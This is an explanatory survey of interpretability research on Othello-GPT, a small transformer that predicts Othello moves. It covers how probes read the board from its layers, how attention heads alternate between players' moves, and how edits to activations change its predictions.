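# How Othello-GPT computes the board: attention heads, neurons and dictionary features

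## The game, the network and what has to be explained

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It predicts the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test whether a network that receives only sequences forms an internal representation of the process that generates them. Its training data contain no board, colours or rules. Even so, a simple classifier can read the contents of all 64 squares from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Othello's rules determine the right answer at every step, but nobody designed the network's method of reaching it, and researchers have been trying to work out that method.

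### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, share a board of eight by eight squares and a supply of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A letter from A to H gives the row and a digit from 0 to 7 the column, so B4 lies directly below A4. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, in the usual arrangement white on D3 and E4 and black on D4 and E3. Black moves first. (Li and colleagues number columns from 1, and the four opening moves they list fit the mirror image of this start, which makes no difference to the rules.)

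The player to move places a disc on an empty square and must flank at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are flanked when they form an unbroken straight line, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns over all the flanked discs, which can lie in up to eight directions from the new disc. A player who cannot flank any disc must pass, and the game ends when neither player can move.

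In a game that opens C3, C4, C5, Black's C3 turns the white disc on D3 black, and White's C4 turns the black disc on D4 white. Black's C5 then turns both C4 and D4 black, because C4 lies between C5 and the black disc on C3 along the row, and D4 lies between C5 and the black disc on E3 along the diagonal. The last two columns below describe the squares relative to the player about to move, with "mine" for that player's discs and "theirs" for the opponent's.

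| Square | Colour before C5 | Colour after C5 | Before, Black to move | After, White to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black | empty | theirs |
| C4 | white | black | theirs | theirs |
| D4 | white | black | theirs | theirs |
| C3 | black | black | mine | theirs |
| D3 | black | black | mine | theirs |
| E3 | black | black | mine | theirs |
| E4 | white | white | theirs | mine |

Because the turn has passed to the other player, the two flipped discs keep their label in relative terms, while every other disc already on the board changes label. This is easy to get backwards when reading results about flips.

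### The network and its training

The input for this game is just the list C3, C4, C5. Li and colleagues use a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where no one can play. The tokens don't specify the colour of the disc. Their initial encodings are random, so the network starts training with no information that C4 is next to C5.

The standard network has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads and a feed-forward block (MLP), and uses vectors of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) analyses a version with 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer, 25.3 million parameters and an input of up to 59 moves, which is enough to predict the last move of a full 60-move game. That version has a 61st token for a pass. In total, there are 64 heads and 16,384 neurons to explain. The MLPs contain about two thirds of the weights.

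Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million synthetic games of legal but otherwise random moves. They also trained a second network on championship games, but nearly all later work concerns the synthetic one. Because the moves are random, the best possible output is a uniform distribution over the legal moves. Before Black's second move in the example, there are five legal squares (B5, C5, D5, E5 and F5), and a random player picks each with probability 1/5. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log q(m), where q(m) is the probability the network gave to the move m actually played. With K equally likely moves, that average is lowest when q(m) = 1/K for each of them and zero for every other move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also describes the ideal output as uniform over the legal moves. This output doesn't depend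 on strategy, and it is the same for any two move lists that lead to the same board with the same player to move.

Li and colleagues say their generator samples uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which, taken literally, would favour moves with many continuations. Cao and colleagues tested a separate corpus of 990,623 synthetic games by comparing the moves that followed each five-move opening with a uniform draw from the legal moves. They found no significant difference for any opening with at least 400 games. Later papers also treat each move in the training games as drawn uniformly from the legal moves, which seems the safer reading.

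Li and colleagues found that, on games held out from training, the trained network's top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they removed one of the four opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. Sampling moves from the whole output distribution is a harsher test, since small probabilities on illegal squares add up over a game. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games this way, 885 were legal from beginning to end. The network therefore approximates the rules very closely but does not implement them exactly.

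Some studies use other networks trained on the same task. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a network with 6 layers, 128 dimensions and 1.2 million parameters. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer network and several smaller ones. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Head and neuron numbers from one network don't apply to another, although the same kinds of component may appear in both.

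### Residual stream, heads and neurons

For each move in the input the network keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the move and its place in the list. Each layer then adds to it in two steps, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write in essentially this form:

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the 8 heads)

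x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into one score, or logit, per token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Layers are numbered 0 to 7, so head 0.4 is head 4 in the first layer, and L1N421 is neuron 421 in the second layer's MLP.

Much of the later work is possible because the residual stream is a plain sum. If x is the residual stream and d is a direction of interest, d·x splits exactly into d·(output of head 0.0) + d·(output of head 0.1) and so on, through every head and neuron that has written to the stream. This decomposition is called direct attribution. It counts only what a component writes itself, so it misses any effect a neuron has by switching off another neuron downstream.

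Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head does two separable things. Its QK circuit decides where to read: it computes a score (W_Q xₜ)·(W_K xⱼ) for the current position t and each position j up to and including t, and a softmax turns these scores into weights aₜⱼ that sum to 1. Its OV circuit decides what to copy, so that the head adds

Σⱼ aₜⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

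to the stream at position t. Once the weights are fixed, the output is linear in what the head reads. He and colleagues use exactly this to trace information backwards from one position to another. (Both formulas leave out constant factors and a rescaling step, LayerNorm, that comes before each component and that He and colleagues approximate as linear.)

An MLP neuron works within a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and adds a constant. It then applies a nonlinear function that lets large positive values through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Finally, it adds its output weights to the stream, scaled by the result. A neuron can thus act as a rough test for a combination of conditions, such as one square being empty and two others holding particular discs, and write to the stream only when they all hold.

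### Reading and editing the board

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these activations after the network has been trained. For each square it learns three directions in the 512-dimensional space, one per possible state, and predicts the state whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty and got error rates above 20% at every layer, so they used nonlinear probes instead. Nanda and colleagues changed the classes to empty, mine or theirs, and their linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly from the middle layers on. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations by x′ = x + αd, where d is a probe direction and α sets the size of the change, and compared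 the network's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, changing the owner of one disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors per position, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves predicted, compared with 2.723 when they left the activations unchanged. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

The example position shows what such an edit should do. After C3, C4, C5, White has three legal moves: B4, C2 and E2. Changing the reading of D4 from theirs to mine, so that the square counts as white, makes B2, B6, D2 and F2 legal too, which raises the total from three to seven. Because one disc can change the list this much, a network that has to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves gains a lot from getting every disc right.

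These experiments establish that the board is in the activations and that later layers use it. They leave open how it got there.

### Whose discs are "mine"

The literature uses the relative labels "mine" and "theirs" in two opposite ways. Hazineh et al. and Cao et al. call the discs of the player about to move "mine", while He et al. use that label for the discs of the player who has just moved. In one position from He et al., White has just played B4 as the eighth move and flipped the disc on C3. They label the white disc on C3 "mine", but under the other convention it is "theirs" because Black moves next. The two conventions agree only on empty squares. From here on, "mine" refers to the player about to move, and findings that use the opposite convention appear with the two labels swapped.

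The same choice fixes the names of two common types of attention head. A mine head reads moves an odd number of steps back, and a theirs head reads moves an even number of steps back, counting the current move as zero. At C5 in the example, White is about to move, so a mine head reads White's only earlier move, C4, and a theirs head reads C5 itself and C3. This counting works only as long as the players alternate. Cao and colleagues point out that a pass leaves no mark in the move list of their games, so the same colour moves twice in a row, and odd and even then no longer match the players as before. They therefore replay each game to find out whose turn it is. Absolute colour hardly matters. Hazineh and colleagues state that White goes first, contrary to Li and colleagues, but the relative labels are the same.

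### The two questions

According to Singh and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. These two steps need separate explanations.

Outside the centre, a square is occupied if and only if its token has appeared in the move list, so a network can compute occupancy by adding up the tokens, as Li and colleagues note. Ownership is much harder to compute. In the example, D4 has no token, yet it has been black, white and black again within three moves, and each change depended on discs elsewhere. A person would keep track by updating the previous board after every move. Nanda and colleagues observe that a transformer cannot do this over a whole game, because it would need about as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has 8 layers for up to 59 moves. When a layer processes the latest move, it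 can read earlier positions only in the state they had reached on entering that same layer. The early layers therefore cannot use the finished board from the previous move, which takes several layers to compute. The network must work out ownership some other way, from partial results.

The second question is how the network turns a board into a set of legal moves. Li and colleagues describe the rule as an OR on top of an AND. The AND is a board pattern made up of an empty square, a line of their discs next to it, and one of my discs at the far end. White's move to B4 in the example is legal because B4 is empty, C4 and D4 are theirs, and E4 is mine. The OR means that a square is legal if at least one such pattern holds in any direction. Single neurons can approximate an AND, so they are a natural place to look for pattern detectors. The network also has to match a uniform target. Before Black's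 second move, C5 was legal through two patterns and B5 through only one, yet both should receive probability 1/5. If components only added to a square's score for each pattern they detected, C5 would be more likely than B5, so something in the network must also even out the scores.

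## What linear probes show from layer to layer

A linear probe reads the board from one layer of the network, so probes at successive layers can show how the reading changes with depth. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. They trained a second set of probes to find the discs that the latest move had flipped. They also applied the network's final linear map to each intermediate layer to see which moves the network would predict if that layer were the last. The table compares the three sets of results.

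| Residual stream after | Squares read correctly (%) | F1 for "flipped this move" | Top choice illegal if decoded here (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 90.9 | 74.8 | 21.5 |
| Layer 1 | 94.8 | 85.8 | 15.2 |
| Layer 2 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 11.2 |
| Layer 3 | 98.3 | 94.8 | 7.9 |
| Layer 4 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 4.9 |
| Layer 5 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 1.5 |
| Layer 6 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 0.4 |
| Layer 7 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 0.1 |

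### Board accuracy

Nanda and colleagues label the table's columns x⁰ to x⁷. The 90.9% under x⁰ must refer to the residual stream after layer 0, although in their notation x⁰ is the stream before any layer has run. At that earlier point, the stream contains only the latest move and its place in the list, so a probe has no information about the other moves. When they tested only whether a square was empty, the probe was right 76.8% of the time before layer 0 and 98.9% of the time after that layer's attention heads had written to the stream. Choosing among three states is harder than telling empty from occupied, so a three-state probe could not reach 90.9% before layer 0.

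Two later papers support this reading. Cao and colleagues trained their own probes and got 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after layers 5, 6 and 7, very close to the 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.5% under x⁵, x⁶ and x⁷. Singh and colleagues also take the original results to mean that accuracy is above 99% from the end of layer 4. The flipped-disc probes had the same set-up and presumably the same labels. The decoded predictions are labelled x¹ to x⁸, so the same point in the network has a number one higher there.

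The same mix-up affects comparisons with black/white probes. Their rows start at 62% to 63%, close to the 61.8% accuracy of always guessing the most common state of each square at each move. Their first column therefore appears to be just the encoding of the latest move, which isn't comparable to the 90.9% beneath it.

Small differences in these percentages matter because a board has 64 squares. At 90.9% accuracy, the probe gets almost six squares wrong on the average board, compared with one square in about every four boards at 99.6%. Nearly all the mistakes after layer 0 are about which player owns a disc, since the network has almost finished computing which squares are empty by then. About half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so the probe assigns roughly one disc in six to the wrong player at that stage.

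Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a baseline for judging how much of the 90.9% comes from tracking flips. He trained classifiers on summaries of the move list that record who placed each disc but don't simulate flips, and they labelled about 81% of squares correctly as empty, mine or theirs. A linear probe on the network reached 99%, which by his calculation closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. On the same scale, 90.9% closes about half the gap, although the two figures come from different tests. The first layer therefore seems to capture a good part of the effect of flips, even though it has no correct earlier board to start from.

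For the absolute labels black, white and empty, Garg's baseline of knowing who placed each disc gives 80% accuracy, while the linear probe reaches only 74%. In Nanda and colleagues' results, the linear black/white probe stays at about 75% from the first layer to the last, so it would not show the layer-by-layer improvement.

### The discs flipped by the latest move

Most squares do not flip on any given move, so a probe could have high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". Nanda and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe predicts. F1 rises from about 75 after layer 0 to 97 after layer 5, then falls slightly.

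As in the earlier example, flipped discs keep their relative label and all other discs switch. The new board can therefore be written down directly from the previous board, the latest move and the list of flipped discs.

To test whether the network uses this direction, Nanda and colleagues picked a random disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the flipped direction for its square from the stream. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal had the disc not flipped. The edit cut the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486, or by about 70%. The earlier experiment, which changed a disc's owner directly, removed about 96% of errors, though on a different set of squares.

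The result is consistent with a separate flip signal that later layers use, but the edit may instead work mainly by changing the disc's represented owner. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved, so it is also labelled "theirs". A probe trained to find flips can partly rely on the "theirs" direction, and subtracting the probe's direction then changes the represented owner as well.

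Cao and colleagues tested more cleanly how the board reading responds to a single flip. They collected 1,000 positions between moves 10 and 34 in which the move played flipped exactly one disc. For each, they found another legal move by the same player that left that disc alone and changed nothing on any line through its square. The two versions differ only in the last move. After layer 5, their readings for the disc differed by an average of 13.98 logits (95% interval 13.86 to 14.10). By that layer, the network distinguishes a move that captures a disc from one that doesn't, and a general preference for squares near recent play could hardly produce this gap.

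### Why the finished board comes too late

Nanda and colleagues call the flipped direction "unexpected" because it looks like one half of a move-by-move board update, which would need more layers than the model's 8.

Suppose the board at move 20 is complete after layer 4. At move 21, the attention heads in layer 4 can read the position of move 20 only as it stood on entering that layer, before the layer's last corrections, so the complete board first becomes readable in layer 5. If the model needed that board to compute the next one, the board at move 21 could be ready after layer 5 at the earliest, move 22 after layer 6 and move 23 after layer 7, leaving no layers for move 24.

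The same argument rules out a single layer that works out all the flips. Whether C5 flips D4 depends on who owns D4, which depends on whether C3 and C4 flipped it. Such a layer would need its own results from earlier moves as input, but those results reach other positions only in the next layer. The network must therefore estimate flips from provisional boards at earlier positions, and it can improve the estimate in the next layer when those boards have improved too.

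A network could compute the board one region at a time, or it could make a rough guess about every square and correct the guesses in later layers. Working by region would waste capacity in the many positions where play hasn't yet reached some regions. Average accuracy would rise gradually in either case, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

The readings for single squares suggest that the network adds up many local rules that are each right most of the time, rather than computing the board region by region. Within one position, the probability that a probe gives to "theirs" for a square often rises and falls several times between layers 0 and 4, and it mostly settles around layer 5. Adding up such rules would naturally produce these reversals, but there is no obvious reason why a region-by-region computation would. These readings use a probe trained on layer 6 for all the layers,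 and early layers might encode the board a little differently. However, Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers have similar directions, so this probably doesn't account for all the movement.

In each layer, the probe reads disc ownership very accurately up to some move number, and then its accuracy begins to drop. Since average accuracy over all moves rises with depth, the drop must come later in the game, or be less steep, in the later layers. We would expect this if corrections travel forward through the move list one layer at a time, with early boards settling first and later positions drawing on them. The pattern doesn't prove this, because late positions are also harder in other ways. They have more discs, many of which have changed hands several times.

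If positions rely on provisional results from earlier ones, training should favor computing information at those earlier positions that only later moves need. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary six-layer Othello network with one trained "myopically", so that training does not adjust the computation at a position to improve later predictions. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network. In the ordinary one, the influence of features computed in advance for later positions generally grew over the game relative to their direct influence. The result is in the direction the depth argument predicts, but the myopic network also trained less stably and never predicted moves as well, and a worse network might represent the board worse for other reasons.

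Edits to the activations also suggest that the board state is not settled in a single layer. Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit the residual stream in several layers before the predictions changed reliably. They suggest that traces of the original board written by earlier layers may remain in the stream, or that later components may undo the edit. Either explanation would make it hard to identify one layer in which the network represents the board. Hazineh and colleagues likewise found that such edits work in certain layers and at certain game lengths, and that the middle layers matter most.

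### Legal moves emerge gradually too

The last column of the table shows that the predictions also improve gradually. The top choice is illegal in 21.5% of positions when decoded straight after layer 0, compared with 85.6% for a randomly initialised network. The final error rate of 0.1% is ten times the rate Li and colleagues reported, but both are tiny compared with the changes between layers.

The decline has two phases. Up to layer 4, each layer removes between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining errors. Layers 5, 6 and 7 each remove about 70% or more. The steeper decline begins just as the accuracy of the board reading passes 99%, which is consistent with the early and middle layers mostly computing the board and the last few mostly computing which moves are legal. But even the earliest layers contain some information about legality. In partly decoded predictions, illegal squares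 next to an occupied square tend to score higher than other illegal squares. A legal move must be next to a disc, but that is far from sufficient, so this looks like a crude first filter that later layers refine.

Decoding an early layer with the final linear map probably understates what the layer contains, because that map is suited to layer 7's output. Layer 0's output doesn't need to be in the same format, since seven more layers will process it. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network, whose output goes directly to the prediction, reached about 95% legal moves rather than 78.5%, although the two networks aren't otherwise comparable.

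### Legal moves before the full board

If the network first computes the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should become correct in an earlier layer than the moves or in the same one. To test this, Nanda and colleagues recorded, for each position, the first layer in which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly and the first layer in which the top N decoded predictions were exactly the N legal moves.

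From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves are often complete in an earlier layer than the board, the reverse of the expected order. The proportion of such positions grows towards the end of the game, as does the proportion in which the probes find no fully correct board in any layer.

Requiring all 64 squares to be right is strict, since one wrong disc in a corner may not affect any legal move. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two looser criteria. The first required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the second counted only a minimum set of squares that make each legal move playable. The moves still came first in many late positions. The second criterion is more informative because it leaves out exactly the discs that don't affect which moves are legal.

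Part of the explanation may be that late positions are easier to solve without the board. As the board fills up, an increasing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Before the sixtieth move of a full game, only one square is empty, and the list of past moves is enough to identify it, whoever owns the discs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network could combine emptiness with other simple features, such as whether a square lies on the edge or is surrounded by one player's discs. They suggest that the network may contain several circuits for legal moves, one of which does not need the whole board, or that it may compute a first estimate by simple means in the early layers and use the board to refine it in the later ones.

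Nanda and colleagues leave open why the board reading declines late in the game. The network may not finish computing the board because its shortcuts are good enough, or it may have learned the shortcuts because it cannot finish in eight layers. The second explanation is plausible because late boards depend on the longest chains of flips, but no experiment so far has distinguished between the two.

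The network's internal board still affects its predictions in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, the predictions matched the altered board with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The average across all positions was 0.10, which is only slightly better. A network that relied only on shortcuts based on which squares are empty would have ignored a change of owner. The evidence therefore fits the second account, in which the board corrects a quick first guess, a little better than a complete switch to some other method. However, the edits can't show how much the board contributes when it is left unedited, and a strong edit could activate a circuit that normally does little late in the game.

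One might expect an imperfect late board to show up as illegal moves. Cao and colleagues, who mainly study how to detect such moves from activations and dictionary features, give a figure of 7.1% at move 58. Their main text describes this as the probability of an illegal next move, but their appendix defines it as a cumulative quantity. If p(t′) is the total probability that the network gives to illegal squares at move t′, the curve shows

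1 − Πₜ′≤ₜ (1 − p(t′))

averaged over the games that are still legal at move t. The 7.1% is thus the accumulated risk over a whole game, and spread evenly it comes to little more than 0.1% per move. A cumulative risk grows even when every move is equally safe, so this figure says little about whether the network gets worse at the end. The probes are better evidence for a late decline in the board, and the low risk of illegal moves suggests that the decline costs the network very little.

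### Structure shared between the squares

So far each square has had its own three directions, 192 in all, as if D4 and D5 had nothing to do with each other. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square s and one vector f for each state c (empty, mine or theirs). A linear map M turns the residual stream x into a matrix B = M(x), and the score for state c on square s is

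score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe has one vector for each square, such as D4, and one for each state, such as "mine", and reuses them in every combination. With 52 numbers per square vector and 2 per state vector, it reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. Two numbers are enough for three states because only the differences between the scores matter. The compression to 52 dimensions is essential, because a probe with as many dimensions as squares could copy the ordinary probes in another form, and the result would mean nothing. Redundancy in the 192 directions does not fully explain the result, since accuracy fell to 85% when Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probes to about the same number of parameters by a standard method that ignores squares and states.

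The square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board. For each square with n neighbours, Lee and colleagues found the n vectors most similar to that square's own, and about 60% of them belonged to actual neighbours. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. It still explained 24% when they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, so some of the layout comes from the statistics of Othello positions and the form of the probe. Only the difference between the two figures points to Othello-GPT itself.

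These vectors are not unique, because stretching or rotating the square or state vectors changes no scores if the map M compensates. Cao and colleagues, who trained the same type of probe, found that an angle between the state vectors varied from 104.5° to 131.3° between training runs while accuracy stayed the same. The geometry from any one run therefore depends partly on how the probe happened to be fitted, and the comparison with baselines is stronger evidence than the shape itself.

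Edits built from the shared vectors change the network's predictions with almost no errors, even when they alter several discs at once. Later layers evidently respond to changes along these directions, as they do with ordinary probes. This doesn't show that any head or neuron processes "D4" and "mine" separately. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network performs tensor products, and they leave the relation to its mechanisms for future work. Their result concerns how the board is stored. It could bear on how the board is computed if someone found, for example, an attention head that uses these shared vectors to move the state of a whole row, but nobody has reported one.

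### What put the information there

The accuracies in the table show how well a linear probe can read the board at each layer, but not how the model computed it. Board accuracy rises from 90.9% to 94.8% in layer 1. Attention heads may have copied ownership from earlier positions, or neurons may have detected flips and relabelled the discs. The layer may also have added no new information and only made existing information easier for a linear classifier to read, for instance by cancelling other signals. The probe would give 94.8% in all of these cases. Its direction is still a useful starting point for direct attribution.

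## Which past moves the attention heads read

Othello-GPT can get information about earlier moves only through its attention heads, and many of them read the move list in a regular pattern. Nanda and colleagues found heads, called "mine" and "theirs" heads, that read every other move. Because the players take turns, each of these heads reads only one player's moves.

Suppose that after C3, C4 and C5, White plays E2, Black plays F4 and White plays E5. Black moves next, and both kinds of head read the list of moves from the position of E5. The weights below are invented for illustration. They halve with each earlier move by the same player and are zero for the other player's moves.

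| Move | Player | Steps back | Mine head | Theirs head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. C3 | Black | 5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2. C4 | White | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3. C5 | Black | 3 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4. E2 | White | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 5. F4 | Black | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 6. E5 | White | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

After Black's next move, every earlier move is one step further back, and the mine head reads White's moves instead, so neither head is tied to one colour. Nanda and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network computes the board in terms of mine and theirs. The pattern fits that view well, but a head that counts steps would separate the moves this way regardless of how later layers used them.

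*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note on the original network, reports that heads 0.0 and 0.7 in layer 0 read all the moves an odd number of steps back, and head 0.2 mostly reads the move one step back. Head 0.6 reads moves an even number of steps back, and head 0.3 mostly reads the move two steps back. (The note's summary lists 0.5 instead of 0.6, apparently by mistake.) Nanda and colleagues divide these five heads into the same two groups but swap the labels "my" and "your". Unlike the theirs head in the table, 0.3 and 0.6 start two steps back and skip the current move. This loses little information because the residual stream at the current position already contains that move.

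The alternation in layer 0 must come almost entirely from a move's position in the move sequence, because the only other information in the residual stream there is the move's square, which doesn't show who played it. He et al. found that a head in the second layer of their smaller network also depends on position, together with features that mark the colour of a move. If heads use position alone, a "mine" head should read the wrong player's moves from before a pass. Comparing games with and without a pass would show whether the heads follow position or player.

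Together, the two groups of heads can give the network information about who placed each disc. Garg's baseline labeled most squares correctly using only that information.

### Head types from layer to layer

Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their 8-layer network into four types, with some heads fitting none of them. Besides mine and theirs heads, they found last-move heads, which read only the current move or the one before it, and first-move heads, which read only the first move of the game. The table gives the percentage of each layer's heads that belong to each type, with layers numbered from 0.

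| Layer | Mine | Theirs | Last move | First move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

Mine and theirs heads make up 41 of the 48 heads in layers 0 to 5 (about 85%), but only about a quarter of the heads in the last two layers.

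Hazineh and colleagues write that the first four layers contain only mine and theirs heads, but their table classes three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 as "other" (each head is 12.5% of its layer). The table is probably right. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note on the original network, describes the attention patterns of heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 as "relatively constant", and these are the three heads left over when layer 0 is divided into mine and theirs heads. A head that reads both players' moves is useful for finding out whether a square is occupied, because it doesn't matter who played there.

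The text and table are also inconsistent about head 5.0. Hazineh and colleagues give it as an example of a first-move head, but their table has practically none in layer 5. The table does have one "other" head in that layer, so 5.0 may look like a first-move head in their sample game without meeting their criterion over many games. They do not state the criterion, and the boundaries between types are partly a matter of degree. Head 0.2 reads mostly one step back, but the table has no last-move heads in layer 0.

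The head numbers agree suspiciously well between the two networks. Hazineh and colleagues say they trained their own network, and training leaves the order of the heads to chance. Yet in both networks, layer 0 has three mine heads, including 0.0, and two theirs heads, including 0.3, and head 4.5 is a last-move head. They may have used the original weights for this analysis or trained from the same random starting point, and either would explain the match.

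In the sample game that Hazineh and colleagues plot, mine and theirs heads in early layers read moves from the whole game so far, while those in later layers read only the most recent ones. This pattern is judged by eye, and heads 0.2 and 0.3 are exceptions because they are already short-range in layer 0. The pattern makes sense because each position contains only its own move on entering layer 0, so the heads have to read every earlier position to collect the whole game. By layer 4, the positions just before the current one contain a nearly complete board, so heads have less need to read further back.

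First-move heads probably do little. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put them somewhere. The first position can attend only to itself, and Black has four possible opening moves, so in any layer that position can hold only four different vectors. In the companion report *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang also tentatively suggest that attending to the first move may be the default state of inactive heads.

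Last-move heads seem to be more important. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the network has largely computed the board by layer 4 and that these heads then read the result. An ablation of the original network supports this for the last layer. It replaces the input to layer 7's MLP with the output of layer 0 plus the output of layer 7's heads, which removes everything that layers 1 to 6 added directly. The network's top choice is then illegal in 0.061% of positions, compared with 0.007% normally. Layer 7's heads must therefore bring in nearly all that the MLP needs from the layers in between. This is hard to reconcile with Chiu and colleagues' other suggestion that the late first-move and last-move heads contribute little to the prediction.

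The split into mine and theirs heads also appears in a network with one layer and eight heads, so it doesn't depend on earlier layers. In that network, Hazineh and colleagues could read the board with a linear probe, but editing the network's representation of the board did not change the predictions in the expected way. Alternating attention therefore doesn't prove that a network uses a board representation. However, as Chiu and colleagues recognise, the edit was a poor test because a one-layer network has no later layer for it to affect.

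### The same pattern in every game

The original network's attention patterns hardly change between games. Over 200 games, the variance of the attention weights, averaged over the heads, is 0.0007. Attention weight also typically falls with distance, as in the invented example.

An average variance of 0.0007 across all heads doesn't by itself show that every attention pattern is fixed. It corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.026, which is small next to a weight of 0.57. But a head that spreads its attention over 15 moves late in the game gives each move only about 0.07, and 0.026 is more than a third of that. The average can also hide a few heads whose patterns change a lot.

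The table of head types provides a second check on whether heads behave the same way in every game. Chiu and colleagues counted the types over the whole synthetic dataset, so a head that never changes type adds exactly 12.5 percentage points to one column. In layers 0 to 5, every share is within 0.6 points of a multiple of 12.5. In the last two layers, some shares are off by two to four points, so a few heads there must change type between games. The patterns seem very stable while the network computes the board and somewhat less stable afterwards.

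Because a head's attention weights are nearly fixed, the game affects its output almost only through the content it copies. At E5 in the example, the mine head gives C5 a weight of 0.29 whether C5 flipped two discs or one. It cannot search the list of moves for the one that last flipped D4. For that move to have more influence than the others, its position must contain a stronger signal about D4, and the conditional logic must come mainly from the MLP neurons.

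*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* gives an example of this split between attention weights and content. In one game, B3 is the thirtieth move. At the next position, head 0.2 adds the information that B3 is no longer empty. Nearly all of this contribution comes from the position where B3 was played, because the attention weights peak one step back, as they do at every position, and the content peaks only at the move B3. The head would have copied any other move from that position in the same way.

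### Attention as a causal graph

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) make the much more ambitious claim that the attention weights in the last layer encode which earlier moves caused each later one. In Othello, one move can make another possible by flipping the disc that the later move needs at the end of its line. In their four-move example, the second move does not depend on the first, the third depends on the first, and the fourth depends on the first two. Their method recovers exactly these links from the weights.

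The method treats each move as a variable in a linear causal model, X = GX + U, where G contains the direct effects of earlier moves and U is independent noise. Solving for X gives

X = (I − G)⁻¹ U

The output of an attention head has a similar form, a matrix of weights times a set of vectors. Rohekar and colleagues therefore rescale the rows of the attention matrix so that its diagonal is 1, and treat the result as (I − G)⁻¹. From this they compute a correlation for each pair of moves. They then build a separate graph for each head, starting with links between all moves and deleting a link when a statistical test finds the two moves independent, given some set of other moves.

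The rescaling cancels when they turn covariances into correlations. If aᵢ is the row of weights with which position i reads the list, the correlation between positions i and j is just

(aᵢ·aⱼ) / (|aᵢ| |aⱼ|)

Two moves therefore count as correlated to the extent that their positions read the same earlier moves.

Rohekar and colleagues score each graph by R = H_ind − H_dep, where H_ind is the entropy of the p-values from tests that found independence and H_dep is the entropy of those from tests that found dependence. The p-values should spread evenly when variables are independent and cluster near zero when they are dependent, so a clear structure gives a high R.

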